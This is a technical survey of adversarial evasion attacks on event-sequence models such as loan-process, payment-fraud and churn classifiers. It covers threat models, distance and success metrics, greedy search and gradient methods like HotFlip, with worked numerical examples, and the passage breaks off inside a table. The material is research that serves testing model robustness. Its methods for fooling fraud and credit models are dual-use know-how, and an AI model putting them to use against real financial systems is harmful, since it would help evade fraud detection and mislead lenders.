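# Adversarial attacks on event sequences and the differentiable surrogates used to find them

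## Event sequences, the models that read them and what counts as an attack

An adversarial attack on an event sequence is a deliberate change to a few recorded events that makes a predictive model give a wrong answer. The sequence might be the steps of a loan application, a customer's card payments or a shopper's clicks on a website. *EBES* (Osin, Udovichenko and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for classifying event sequences, characterises them by the irregular gaps between events and the mix of categories and numbers in each event.

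Research on adversarial attacks developed mostly around images, where an attacker can change every pixel by an amount too small to notice. An event such as a credit check can't be adjusted this way because it either happened or didn't. The attacker has to replace it, move it or add another event beside it. Many techniques in this field get around this by replacing the discrete choice with a smooth function, called a differentiable surrogate. The attacker uses the surrogate's gradient to find a damaging direction, then converts the result back into real events.

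### One loan application

Stevens, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Realistic Adversarial Examples for Business Processes using Variational Autoencoders*, give a miniature example of the data. A man named Tom applies for a loan of 250,000, and the bank's software records four steps:

| Event | Activity | Time | Resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enter Loan Application | 23:00 | R5 |
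| 2 | Initial Review | 23:25 | R2 |
| 3 | Document Verification | 23:35 | R2 |
| 4 | Credit Check | 23:56 | R2 |

The bank rejects the application.

Each row is an event, which is one recorded occurrence with a type, a time and often other attributes, such as the resource (whoever or whatever carried out the step). People who study business processes call the type an activity, while those who model timed events with marked temporal point processes call it a mark. In *Differentiable Adversarial Attacks for Marked Temporal Point Processes*, Chakraborty, Gupta and colleagues (2025) write an event as just a pair of time and mark.

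Tom's four events, in chronological order, form a trace, and a collection of traces is an event log. The example log also contains a trace for Sarah, who asks for 390,000 and gets it after two recorded events. The first few events of a trace are a prefix. Prefixes matter because a prediction about Tom's loan is only useful before the bank decides.

### Three things to predict

Stevens and colleagues predict the outcome of a case, such as whether the bank will accept or reject Tom, given his first two or three events. The model outputs a probability, and a threshold converts it into one of the two outcomes.

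Banks also want to know things about their clients that they can't learn from any single event. Fursov, Morozov and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records*, trained models on payment histories from three financial institutions to give each client one label: an age group, whether the client will leave, or whether the client will default on consumer credit. Each payment consists of a merchant category code (such as drugstore, cash machine or bookshop), an amount and a time. The average history length ranges from about 43 to 268 payments across the datasets. The models make many mistakes even without an attack. Those built on a GRU, a type of recurrent network, correctly labelled 56% of test clients on one of the two age datasets and 86% on credit default.

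The third task is to predict the next event and when it will happen. After Document Verification, the right answer for Tom is a Credit Check 21 minutes later. Tax and colleagues, in *Predictive Business Process Monitoring with LSTM Neural Networks* (2016), trained recurrent networks to predict both the activity and the time. Yeh and colleagues describe a similar Visa model for card payments in *TREASURE* (2025). It predicts sixteen attributes of a cardholder's next transaction, and *CADENCE* (2026) reports that it was trained on six billion transactions. The Visa team also tests how well the model detects abnormal behaviour, which gives fraudsters a reason to fool it.

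*David vs. Goliath in Next Activity Prediction* (Weytjens and Weber, 2026) compared neural networks, including language models of up to 4 billion parameters, with a counting rule that predicts whichever activity most often follows the current one. On five of seven event logs, the language models did not beat the rule. The rule uses only the last event, so changing an earlier event cannot affect its prediction. Where the rule does about as well as a large network, the last event probably carries most of the usable signal, and an attacker targeting next-event prediction would do well to start there.

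### From an event to a vector

Neural networks work on numbers, so the activity needs a numerical form. The simplest is a one-hot vector, a list with one place for each possible activity. It has a 1 in the place of the activity that occurred and 0 everywhere else. If the four activities in Tom's trace were the only ones, Credit Check would be (0, 0, 0, 1) and Initial Review (0, 1, 0, 0). Real vocabularies are bigger. Weytjens and Weber use a log on building permits that has 324 classes.

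One-hot vectors place every pair of different activities equally far apart, so most current models turn the one-hot vector into an embedding, a shorter list of numbers learned in training. If x is the one-hot vector, written as a row, and E is a table with one row per activity, the embedding is the product xE, which is the row of E for that activity. The product is also defined for a vector such as (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5), which is half Document Verification and half Credit Check, although no log could contain such an event. Differentiable surrogates make heavy use of this property.

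Models combine the embedding with the event's other attributes. Weytjens and Weber rescale the numerical attributes, such as elapsed time, map them to a vector of the same length as the embedding, and add the two. *User-Centric Modeling of Transactional Sequences with Explainable State Space Models* (2026) instead concatenates the vectors and encodes time as the gap since the previous event.

A sequence encoder then combines the event vectors into one summary of the prefix. An LSTM, a recurrent network with a memory, processes the events one at a time and updates its state after each one. A Transformer relates all the events to one another at once. A final layer converts the summary into a probability for each possible outcome, label or next activity.

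For logistic regression and models built from decision trees, Stevens and colleagues replace the sequence with counts of how often each activity occurs in the prefix. Swapping Tom's Credit Check with his Document Verification doesn't change these counts, so an attack that only reorders activities cannot change the model's prediction.

### What makes a change an attack

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes adversarial examples as inputs with small, intentionally worst-case changes that lead a model to a confident wrong answer. An attack differs from noise because the attacker searches for the damaging change.

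In its taxonomy of attacks, the US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes evasion, which alters the input to a trained model, from poisoning, which interferes with training. Editing Tom's trace just before the bank's model scores it would be evasion, while planting false traces in the log used to train the bank's next model would be poisoning. Stevens et al. and Fursov et al. consider only evasion.

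Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the target model, the one the attack is meant to mislead. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute its gradients, while a black-box attacker lacks this access. NIST justifies studying white-box attacks as a way to test models against the worst possible adversary. Stevens and colleagues include their own white-box method only as a benchmark, arguing that real adversaries rarely have access to a model's internals.

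A black-box attacker can still use gradients by computing them on a substitute model. In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) describe how this works for ordinary classifiers. The attacker trains the substitute and builds adversarial examples against it, because examples that mislead one model often mislead another. The paper leaves the extension to recurrent networks for future work. Fursov and colleagues made that extension for payments, training the target on 65% of each dataset and the substitute on the remaining 35%.

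This black-box setting is generous to the attacker, who holds thousands of labelled client histories from the same bank. Under NIST's definitions, an attacker with data distributed like the training data is gray-box, between white-box and black-box. Papers on event sequences often use "black-box" to mean only that the attacker lacks the target's parameters, so the success rates they report as black-box may depend on access to such data.

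There is one more condition, and it causes more trouble than the others. If a change to the input also changes the correct answer, a model that changes its prediction has made no mistake. Attacks therefore rest on label invariance, the assumption that the correct label is the same before and after. Stevens and colleagues state it formally. Let σ be the original trace, σ′ the altered one, f the model, and y and y′ the correct labels of the two traces. A successful attack requires

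f(σ) = y,  y′ = y  and  f(σ′) ≠ f(σ).

The first part requires the model to be right before the attack. On the age dataset, where accuracy is 56%, 44 of every 100 clients fail that test. The second part is label invariance, the assumption that the edit leaves the true label unchanged, and how safe it is depends on the task. Two extra purchases don't change a client's age, but enough of them might change whether the client repays a loan. For Tom, the assumption is that the bank would still have turned him down if it had recorded a different third step, and the data can't show whether it would have. The data can also be ambiguous without an attack. Stevens and colleagues had to offer an option to remove traces with identical activities but different outcomes, because such a trace could count as its own adversarial example.

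*πCreds* (Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting in which an attack doesn't have to preserve the original label. A language model privately reads a person's purchase history and issues a credential, for instance that the holder has expertise in home espresso. Nobody who checks the credential sees the history, so the attacker has no reason to keep the original label intact. The claim only has to be false of the altered history. Someone who buys a few grinders to look like an expert has attacked the system, whether or not the purchases changed what an honest assessment would say. Breckenridge and colleagues point out that this makes the attacker's job easier than under the usual definition.

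### A gradient step, and why it lands on no event

For continuous inputs, the standard simple attack is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here x is the input, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and J the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the rate at which the loss changes as each number in the input increases. The method keeps only the sign of each rate and moves every input number by the same small amount ε in the direction that increases the loss.

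Small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a model's output. Goodfellow and colleagues show that when each of a linear model's n inputs changes by at most ε, the output can change by εmn, where m is the average size of the weights, so the possible change grows with the number of inputs. A logistic regression trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s went from a 1.6% error rate to 99% when ε was 0.25, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1.

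The same step can be applied to Tom's Credit Check, (0, 0, 0, 1). If the signs of the gradient are plus, minus, plus, minus and ε is 0.1, the result is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.9), which doesn't represent any activity. Rounding to the largest entry gives Credit Check again, so the attack fails. Changing the activity requires an ε above 0.5, which is not a small step. At 0.6 the vector is (0.6, −0.6, 0.6, 0.4), a tie between Enter Loan Application and Document Verification, because the sign of the gradient doesn't show which of them would harm the prediction more.

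Using embeddings doesn't solve the problem, because a small step can still land on a point that represents no event. Suppose Credit Check sits at (1.0, 0.2) and Document Verification at (0.4, 0.9). Moving 0.1 in each coordinate from Credit Check can lead to (0.9, 0.3), where there is no activity, and the nearest one is still Credit Check. As Papernot and colleagues write, "the set of legitimate word embeddings is finite." An attacker can follow the gradient and then pick a real event near the resulting point, but that event may be far from where the gradient was measured, and the loss isn't guaranteed to rise there. Attacks on events therefore differ from attacks on continuous data. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of trustworthy AI in finance, observes that attacks on price series spread small changes over many time points, while attacks on transactions completely change a few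 records.

Times are a partial exception because they are continuous, but changing them enough can reorder events. Tom's Initial Review comes ten minutes before his Document Verification, so delaying the review by nine minutes keeps the order, while delaying it by eleven reverses it. Chakraborty and colleagues show that, in models of timed events, the model's summary of the sequence can change abruptly when two events swap places. A gradient computed before the swap does not reflect that change.

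### Four operations, and who can perform them

An attacker can change an event sequence in four basic ways. An attack can also delete events, though usually as a by-product. Some of the methods that Stevens and colleagues test rebuild the whole trace, and the result can be shorter or longer than the original.

| Operation | Example in Tom's trace | Can a cardholder do it to payments? | What it takes in a business process |
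|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | Credit Check becomes a second Initial Review | No, past payments stand | Control over which steps staff perform or record |
| Insert | A second Credit Check at the end | Yes, by making a new payment | An extra step, or a false entry |
| Reorder | Credit Check before Document Verification | Only among payments still to come | Control over the workflow or the log |
| Re-time | Initial Review at 23:30 | Only by choosing when to pay | Delaying a step, or editing its timestamp |

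In payments, the limits on an attacker are fairly clear. Fursov and colleagues note that an attacker can often only add transactions to the end of the sequence. Breckenridge and colleagues apply the same limit to purchase histories, where the attacker can append purchases but cannot rewrite old ones or invent goods that no marketplace sells. They also argue that the sensible limit on such an attacker is money, since an extra purchase has a price but there is no good way to judge whether it is noticeable. Fursov and colleagues test replacing existing transactions too, but those results are better evidence of how fragile the models are than of what a client could do.

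It is less clear who would attack a business process. Stevens and colleagues replace activities in the last event, in every event, or in a chosen number of events. When they replace a chosen number, they allow an activity only at positions where it has already appeared in the log, which roughly guards against breaking the rules of the process. They do not say who would carry out such an attack, and their stated purpose, testing whether models hold up under malicious, faulty or noisy data, does not require an attacker. The attack is harder to picture as a security threat. Tom can choose when to apply and perhaps how quickly to send his documents, but he does not control the order of the bank's checks, so replacing or reordering them would take an employee or someone with write access to the log.

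## Measuring the change and the damage

An attack on an event sequence should make a small change and do a lot of damage, so researchers measure both. Neither has a standard measure, and papers sometimes use the same name for different formulas.

### Counting edits

The Levenshtein distance, the most common edit distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into another. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i events of sequence a and the first j events of sequence b. Then D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j, because one of the two sequences is empty, and otherwise

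D(i, j) = min{ D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + [aᵢ ≠ bⱼ] }

The three options delete an event, insert an event, or pair the last two events with each other. The square bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

Under the Levenshtein distance, replacing Tom's Credit Check with a second Initial Review counts as one edit, and so does adding a second Credit Check. Swapping his Credit Check with his Document Verification counts as two. The Damerau-Levenshtein distance, which Stevens and colleagues report, counts a swap of neighbouring events like these as one edit. Neither distance includes times, so delaying an event changes neither unless it moves the event past another.

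Papers on event sequences use "word error rate" to mean either the number of edits or that number divided by a sequence length. The term comes from speech recognition, where it means the number of edits divided by the length of the correct sentence. Fursov and colleagues use it for the number of edits in their 2021 study of payments. *Gradient-based adversarial attacks on categorical sequence models via traversing an embedded world* (Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues, 2020), which introduced an attack called CASCADA, reports a normalised rate, the number of edits divided by the length of the longer sequence. One replacement in Tom's trace gives a word error rate of 1 in the payments study and a normalised rate of 0.25 in the CASCADA paper.

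An edit count also depends on which events are treated as identical. For one set of card payments, the CASCADA paper combines the merchant category, the transaction type and the amount into a single code, with amounts sorted into ten equal-sized groups. Raising an amount therefore counts as a full edit if the new amount falls in a higher group, and as no change otherwise.

Edit distance moves in whole steps and gives no useful gradient, so some attacks use a neural network trained to estimate it.

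### Distances that disagree

Stevens and colleagues measure the same attacks in several ways. The figures below are for prefixes averaging 31 events from a Dutch financial institution's log of loan applications. Each attack replaces activities in place.

| Events attacked | Success rate | Damerau-Levenshtein | L1 | L2 | Earth mover's | Common prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last one | 14% | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 6.10 | 30 |
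| Three | 12% | 3.00 | 6.00 | 2.45 | 6.18 | 8 |
| All | 41% | 29.40 | 59.77 | 7.70 | 4.20 | 0 |

L1 is the sum of the absolute differences between the two inputs, and L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Replacing an activity in a one-hot vector turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, so k replacements give an L1 of 2k and an L2 of √(2k). These formulas don't hold for insertions. If the attacker puts a Credit Check at the front of Tom's trace, the edit distance is 1, but every later event moves along one place. Comparing the traces position by position, with zeros filling the empty place at the end of the original, gives an L1 of 9.

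The common prefix is the number of events that the two traces share from the start. It shows where the first change occurs but not how many changes follow it.

Earth mover's distance, also called Wasserstein distance, treats each sequence as a set of piles of earth and finds the cheapest way to turn one set into the other. If Cᵢⱼ is the cost of moving one unit from pile i to pile j, and πᵢⱼ is the amount moved, the distance is

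EMD = min over π of Σᵢⱼ πᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ

where the amounts leaving and arriving must match the two sets of piles. Stevens and colleagues use it to compare the underlying distributions of the original and altered traces. On the loan log, it ranks replacing every event as a smaller change than replacing one. Anyone choosing the subtlest of these attacks would get opposite answers from the edit distance and the earth mover's distance.

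The paper's summary of these results doesn't always match its figures. The summary says earth mover's distances are generally lower for attacks that pass the edited trace through an autoencoder, a network that compresses a trace and rebuilds it. This is true on the building-permit logs, where the distances are about 14 for the autoencoder attacks and between 31 and 74 for the direct ones. On the loan log, however, they are about 15 for the autoencoder attacks and 4 to 6 for the direct ones.

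Stevens and colleagues also sort individual attacks by edit distance and earth mover's distance, after adjusting for prefix length. Attacks with a high edit distance and a below-median earth mover's distance succeed up to 60% of the time, compared with about 20% for attacks with a high earth mover's distance and a low or moderate number of edits. In these logs, the number of edits therefore predicts damage better than the earth mover's distance does.

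Another measure is the straight-line distance between the autoencoder's compressed versions of the two traces. Stevens and colleagues use it to choose the closest of several candidate attacks, but they warn that a small change in the compressed version can produce a large change in the rebuilt trace.

Even a few edits can leave a strange sequence. Perplexity measures how surprising a sequence is to a language model trained on real ones:

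PP(x) = P(x)^(−1/n)

where P(x) is the probability the model gives to the whole sequence and n is its length. If the model gives each event a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4. In the CASCADA paper's payment data, Fursov and colleagues compare a random search with HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to choose replacements. HotFlip has a normalised word error rate of 0.10, against 0.56 for the random search, but its sequences have the higher log perplexity, 5.15 against 4.29. It changes much less and produces something less ordinary.

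The payments study adds two simpler checks. The diversity rate is the number of different events an attack uses, divided by the size of the vocabulary. The repetition rate is the share of added events that already appear in the client's history.

### More noise can mean less change

For timed events, a distance has to account for both when things happen and what happens. Xiao, Farajtabar and colleagues (2017), in *Wasserstein Learning of Deep Generative Point Process Models*, adapted the earth mover's distance to event times. When two sequences have the same number of events, the cheapest plan pairs the first event with the first, the second with the second and so on, and the distance is the sum of the time differences. When one sequence has extra events, its leftover events at the end are paired with the end of the observation window, T:

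Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ |tᵢ − τᵢ| + Σᵢ₌ₙ₊₁ᵐ (T − τᵢ)

Here t₁ to tₙ are the times in the shorter sequence and τ₁ to τₘ those in the longer one. Suppose the original events occur at times 1, 2, 5 and 6 and the window closes at T = 10. Adding an event at time 9 gives a distance of 1, while adding one at time 3 gives a distance of 7. In general, adding an event at time s gives a distance of T − s. An edit count would be 1 in either case, but this distance is close to zero for additions near the end of the window.

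Chakraborty and colleagues adapt this distance to sequences of equal length and add a penalty for marks that don't match. They also measure every time from the first event of its own sequence, because datasets rarely record when monitoring began and a fixed starting point would strongly affect the result. Their distance is

Dist(H, H′) = Σᵢ ( |(tᵢ′ − t₁′) − (tᵢ − t₁)| + ρ · [cᵢ′ ≠ cᵢ] )

H is the original sequence and H′ the altered one, both sorted by time. The i-th event has time tᵢ and mark cᵢ, and ρ is the penalty, in units of time, for one mismatched mark. Switching from hours to minutes without changing ρ therefore makes each mismatch count a sixtieth as much relative to the time differences.

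The table compares two ways of delaying four events, A, B, C and D, that originally occur at times 1, 2, 5 and 6. Times in the table are measured from the first event.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A at 0 | B at 1 | C at 4 | D at 5 |
| All four delayed by 10 | A at 0 | B at 1 | C at 4 | D at 5 |
| Only B delayed by 3.5 | A at 0 | C at 4 | B at 4.5 | D at 5 |

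Delaying all four events by 10 units each adds 40 units of delay in total, but the distance is 0 because the order and the gaps stay the same. Delaying only B by 3.5 units moves it past C. The time at the second position is now 3 units later and the time at the third is 0.5 units later, for a total time difference of 3.5. The marks at both positions also differ from the original, so the distance is 3.5 + 2ρ.

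More noise therefore doesn't always mean more change. In an image attack, limiting the noise on each pixel limits the change to the image. Limiting the delay of each timed event doesn't control this distance in the same way, because the distance depends on whether the delays are similar and whether any event overtakes another. As B's delay grows, the distance grows smoothly until B passes C, then jumps by 2ρ.

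An attack with a distance of 0 can still be harmful. A ten-hour delay would turn Tom's application at 23:00 into one at 09:00, which matters to any model that uses the time of day. Each offset is measured from the first event, so delaying only A by 0.5 changes the offsets of all three later events and gives a distance of 1.5, while delaying only D by 0.5 gives a distance of 0.5. In a sequence of 300 events, the average length in one of the datasets that Chakraborty and colleagues use, delaying only the first event by 0.5 would give a distance of 149.5.

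The attack by Chakraborty and colleagues also minimises a slightly different distance from the one they define. The version they optimise doesn't subtract the first event's time, and it replaces the count of mismatched marks with an expected count from the model. Delaying all four events by 10 gives a distance of zero under their definition, but the attack penalises it with a distance of 40.

### How often the prediction changes

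The most common measure of damage is the success rate, the share of attacks that change the model's answer. Papers differ on which inputs to include. *Perturbations in the Wild*, a study of attacks on text, uses only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack, as *Perturbations in the Wild* (2022) sets out in its definition:

success rate = (correct predictions that the attack flips) / (correct predictions before the attack)

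The choice of denominator for the success rate matters most for weak models. If a model labels 56 of 100 clients correctly and an attack flips 28 of those, the success rate is 50% when divided by the correctly labeled clients and 28% when divided by all clients. Stevens and colleagues describe their rate as relative to the number of inputs, but they attack only correctly classified traces, so both denominators give the same rate.

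Fursov and colleagues instead report adversarial accuracy. They describe it as the share of examples that the model still classifies correctly after the attack, but their formula is

AA = (1/N) Σᵢ [f(xᵢ′) = f(xᵢ)]

which compares the new prediction with the old one and never uses the correct label. Their results fit the formula better than the description. Against one model with an accuracy of 66.8%, for instance, an attack leaves an adversarial accuracy of 82%. An attack is unlikely to make a model that much more accurate, but it could easily leave 82% of predictions unchanged.

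If adversarial accuracy is the share of predictions an attack leaves unchanged, it doesn't determine how often the attack succeeds on clients the model classified correctly. On the age dataset, where the model is right for 56.2% of clients, one attack adds two payments and leaves an adversarial accuracy of 45%, so it changes 55% of predictions. Based on the published averages, its success rate among correctly classified clients could be anywhere from 20% to 98%. The rate is 20% if the attack changed every wrong prediction (43.8% of all clients) and correct predictions for only 11.2% of all clients, and 98% if every prediction it changed had been right.

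Success rates and adversarial accuracy count a flip the same way however narrow it is. The drop in probability shows how far the model moved:

PD = (1/N) Σᵢ ( p(xᵢ) − p(xᵢ′) )

*Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attacks on Categorical Sequence Classifiers* (Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the DILMA attack, defines p as the probability of the true class. The payments study describes it less precisely, as the model's confidence in its response. In a two-way prediction, a fall in p from 0.52 to 0.48 changes the predicted class, but a larger fall from 0.90 to 0.55 does not. In the payments study, one attack changes 51% of age predictions with an average drop in p of only 0.04, while another changes 56% of credit-default predictions with a drop of 0.22. Many of the age predictions were probably borderline before the attack, which would fit Fursov and colleagues'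 finding that their attacks work best on borderline cases.

Accuracy can hide nearly all of an attack's damage when one outcome is rare. In the DILMA paper's health insurance data, 1.5% of cases are fraud, so a model that never reports fraud would be right 98.5% of the time, and the target model is right 99% of the time. An attack that concealed every fraud would lower the target model's accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points. *FraudBench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on financial risk models, calls for measures that are sensitive to the rare class. The CASCADA paper reports the drop in ROC AUC, the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A model that gives every case the same score has an AUC of 0.5, however rare fraud is.

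### Errors in time and type

When the model predicts the next event, Chakraborty and colleagues use two scores. Mean absolute error is the average gap between the actual and predicted times, and mark accuracy is the share of event types predicted correctly:

MAE = (1/n) Σᵢ |tᵢ − t̂ᵢ|  and  MPA = (1/n) Σᵢ [cᵢ = ĉᵢ]

Hats denote predictions, and the correct answers come from the original sequence. A successful attack raises the time error and lowers the mark accuracy, but an attack can do one without the other. On data from the shopping site Taobao, an image attack adapted to event sequences cut mark accuracy from 43.7% to 19.2% but improved the model's time predictions, reducing the error from 0.973 to 0.721. On electricity data, the same attack raised the time error more than sevenfold and left mark accuracy at 93%.

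The time error can also grow without any measured change to the sequence. Suppose a model predicts the next time by adding a gap to the last recorded time. If its predictions were perfect before, delaying the whole history by 10 units would make each prediction 10 units late. The mean absolute error would be 10, but the distance defined by Chakraborty and colleagues would be 0.

### One score for both

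An attack can usually do more damage if it makes more edits, which is why unequal budgets make success rates hard to compare. Fursov and colleagues, in the DILMA paper, combine the two in a normalised accuracy drop, which divides each flipped prediction by its number of edits, wᵢ:

NAD = (1/N) Σᵢ [f(xᵢ′) ≠ f(xᵢ)] / wᵢ

The payments study and *A Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attack on Text Classifiers* (2021) use the same formula. An attack that flips every prediction with one edit gets the best possible score, which is 1.

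Very different attacks can get the same score. An attack that always flips the prediction with two edits scores 1/2 = 0.5, and so does an attack that uses a single edit and works half the time (1/2 × 1 = 0.5). A bank would have good reason to worry more about the first attack, because it never fails and two extra payments cost little.

The CASCADA paper uses the same name for a different formula. This formula includes only inputs the model classified correctly and weights each flip by (L − w)/(L − 1), where L is the length of the longer sequence. If L is 10 and the model classified every input correctly, the attack that always works with two edits scores about 0.89, and the one that works half the time still scores 0.5.

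Even this milder version can rank a less damaging attack above a more damaging one. On the CASCADA paper's payment data, HotFlip lowers accuracy by 0.26 and scores 0.623, while a guided random search lowers accuracy by 0.55 but scores only 0.333 because it changes far more of each sequence. Fursov and colleagues acknowledged that the metric "puts too significant emphasis on WER values". The formula in the later papers penalises extra edits even more heavily.

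It also limits the score of attacks that make a fixed number of edits. In the payments study, an attack with full access to the model added four payments and changed 100% of predictions, to the nearest percent, on one age dataset. The attack scored 0.25, the maximum for four edits.

The formula divides by the number of edits, so it is undefined when an attack makes none. The DILMA paper assumes at least one edit, but its results include an attack on payment histories that averages 0.33 edits per history. Since edits are whole numbers, that attack must have left at least two-thirds of the histories unchanged. Those attempts failed, and the formula gives 0/0 for each of them unless the software treats the result as zero.

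Average edit counts can mislead in the other direction. On the second age dataset in the payments study, an attack that replaces payments changes 79% of predictions and averages 3.46 edits. If every client had needed 3.46 edits, the normalised accuracy drop would be about 0.23, but Fursov and colleagues report 0.71. The drop can be that high only if replacing a single payment was enough for at least six in ten clients and a minority of difficult cases raised the average.

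## Replacing events by search and by gradient estimates

Suppose a sequence has 50 events and each event can be any of 400 types. An attacker who replaces one event has 50 × 399 = 19,950 options. Replacing two events gives 1,225 pairs of positions with 399² ways to fill each pair, or about 195 million options. Replacing three gives about 1.2 trillion. At 10,000 model runs a second, trying every option takes about two seconds for one replacement, more than five hours for two and almost four years for three.

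*Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proves that finding the best set of replacements is NP-hard. Attackers therefore look for a good set rather than the best one, either by testing replacements one at a time or by using the model's gradient to guess which ones are worth testing.

### Greedy search

Greedy search tries every possible replacement of one event, keeps the most damaging one and repeats the process on the altered sequence. For two replacements in the 50-event sequence, this takes about 40,000 model runs instead of 195 million. The number of runs still grows with sequence length and the number of event types, and *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs* (2022) describes the computation as prohibitive when either is large.

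Greedy search can also miss replacements that only work together. Suppose the bank's model gives Tom a 10% chance of acceptance. Replacing his second event raises this to 20%, his third to 12%, and his fourth to 11%, but replacing the third and fourth together raises it to 70%. With a budget of two replacements, greedy search replaces the second event first and can then no longer replace both the third and fourth. *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack & Adversarial Training* (2022) also criticizes greedy search for usually finding weak attacks.

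In *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2018) reduce the number of model runs by choosing the positions before the types. Their Greedy Attack masks each event in turn with a neutral placeholder, such as the zeros used to pad short sequences, and measures how much the prediction worsens. It keeps the k positions where masking worsened the prediction most and tries every allowed type at each. With d events and W allowed types, this takes about d + kW model runs, which is 50 + 2 × 400 = 850 for two replacements in the 50-event sequence.

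Yang and colleagues tested the attack on a network that classified film reviews averaging 326 words. Replacing two words per review lowered the network's agreement with its original predictions by 75%. The paper's faster Gumbel attack, which trains a network to choose which words to replace and what to replace them with, lowered agreement by 25%.

Masking measures how much the model relies on the existing event, not how much a replacement could change the prediction. If the bank's model ignores Tom's Initial Review, masking it has no effect, so the attack skips that position even if replacing the review with a second Credit Check would change the prediction.

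### When greedy search comes close to the best result

Lei and colleagues show that greedy search has a guarantee if each further change brings diminishing returns. Let f(S) be the highest probability of the wrong answer that the attacker can reach by changing only the events at the positions in S. The function f is submodular if

f(X ∪ {i}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {i}) − f(Y)

whenever Y contains every position in X and i is outside Y. In other words, position i adds at least as much to a small set as to a larger one. Tom's example breaks this condition. His fourth event adds 1 percentage point on its own but 58 points once the attacker can also change the third.

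If f is submodular, greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible increase. Suppose the attacker can change m events, and let the gap be the difference between the current probability and the best achievable one. Adding the best m positions to the current set would close the gap. Because returns diminish, the gains from adding each of these positions separately sum to at least the gap, so at least one of them closes 1/m of it or more. Greedy search chooses the position with the largest gain, so each step closes at least 1/m of the remaining gap. After m steps, at most (1 − 1/m)ᵐ of the original gap remains, which is 25% for two replacements, 30% for three and never more than 1/e, about 37%.

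The proof applies to a search that can revise its earlier replacements whenever it adds a position, because f(S) is the best result over all the positions in S together. Ordinary greedy search does not change its earlier replacements.

Few real models meet the conditions under which Lei and colleagues prove submodularity. One proof covers a convolutional network, which scans the sequence through short windows with a set of pattern detectors. The windows can't overlap, the final weights can't be negative, and the attacker can use only replacements that raise the output of every detector. The other proof covers a recurrent network whose memory is a single number. Its recurrent and output weights must be positive, and the slope of its activation function must never increase. The standard activation functions ReLU, tanh and sigmoid all violate that last condition for some inputs. The LSTM they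 attack in their experiments has 512 hidden units, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

### Moving an embedding to the nearest real event

A gradient can replace many of these model runs. An attacker can apply the fast gradient sign method to an event's embedding in three steps:

1. Move each coordinate of the embedding by ε in the direction that increases the loss.
2. Find the real event whose embedding is nearest to the new point.
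3. Put that event into the sequence and check whether the prediction changes.

Fursov and colleagues test a version that changes one randomly chosen event. *TextBugger* (2018) describes another version that adds the noise to the whole text before looking for the nearest words. *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) points out that replacing every word with a neighbour tends to produce nonsense.

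The result depends heavily on ε. In the earlier example, Credit Check is embedded at (1.0, 0.2) and Document Verification at (0.4, 0.9). Suppose Initial Review is at (0.9, 0.6), Enter Loan Application is at (−0.8, 0.3), and the gradient at Credit Check is (−0.2, 0.6), so the attacker lowers the first coordinate and raises the second. The nearest activity is still Credit Check with ε = 0.1, but it is Initial Review with ε = 0.3 and Document Verification with ε = 0.5. The attacker cannot know in advance which of these values will do the most damage.

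Using gradients to choose real replacements in a sequence goes back to Papernot and colleagues' 2016 attack on recurrent networks, which doesn't need an ε. They unroll the network into one copy per time step to compute how its output depends on each word's embedding. For a given word, they find whether each coordinate of its embedding should increase or decrease to weaken the current prediction. They then choose the dictionary word whose embedding differs from the original in the most similar pattern of increases and decreases.

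The attack repeated this until the prediction changed, and it fooled a sentiment classifier on all 2,000 film reviews in the training set. It replaced an average of 9.18 words in reviews averaging 71 words. In one negative review, it replaced the opening "I" with "Excellent". Before the attack, the classifier was right on every training review but on only 78% of new ones, so new reviews might need a different number of replacements.

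Matching only the directions ignores how far each coordinate moves. In Tom's example, all three replacements lower the first coordinate and raise the second, so they tie. Ties are less likely with the 128 coordinates that Papernot and colleagues use, but a tiny move in an important coordinate still counts as much as a large one. Of the six methods Yang and colleagues compare, this is the only one whose success they rate as low.

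### HotFlip

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, score every real replacement directly, so the attacker doesn't have to move to an artificial point first. Replacing type a with type b lowers one entry of the one-hot vector by 1 and raises another by 1, so HotFlip estimates the resulting change in the loss J as

∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a = (e_b − e_a) · ∇ₑJ

Here x_a and x_b are the two entries of the one-hot vector, e_a and e_b are the embeddings of the two types, and ∇ₑJ is the gradient at the current embedding. The two sides are equal because the embedding is the one-hot vector multiplied by the embedding table. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses the form on the right and picks the position and token with the highest score.

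For Document Verification, the change in embedding is (0.4 − 1.0, 0.9 − 0.2) = (−0.6, 0.7). Its dot product with the gradient is (−0.6)(−0.2) + (0.7)(0.6) = 0.54. The table gives the scores for all three replacements, along with invented results from running the model on each altered trace.

| Replacement for Credit Check | Change in embedding | HotFlip estimate | Actual change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
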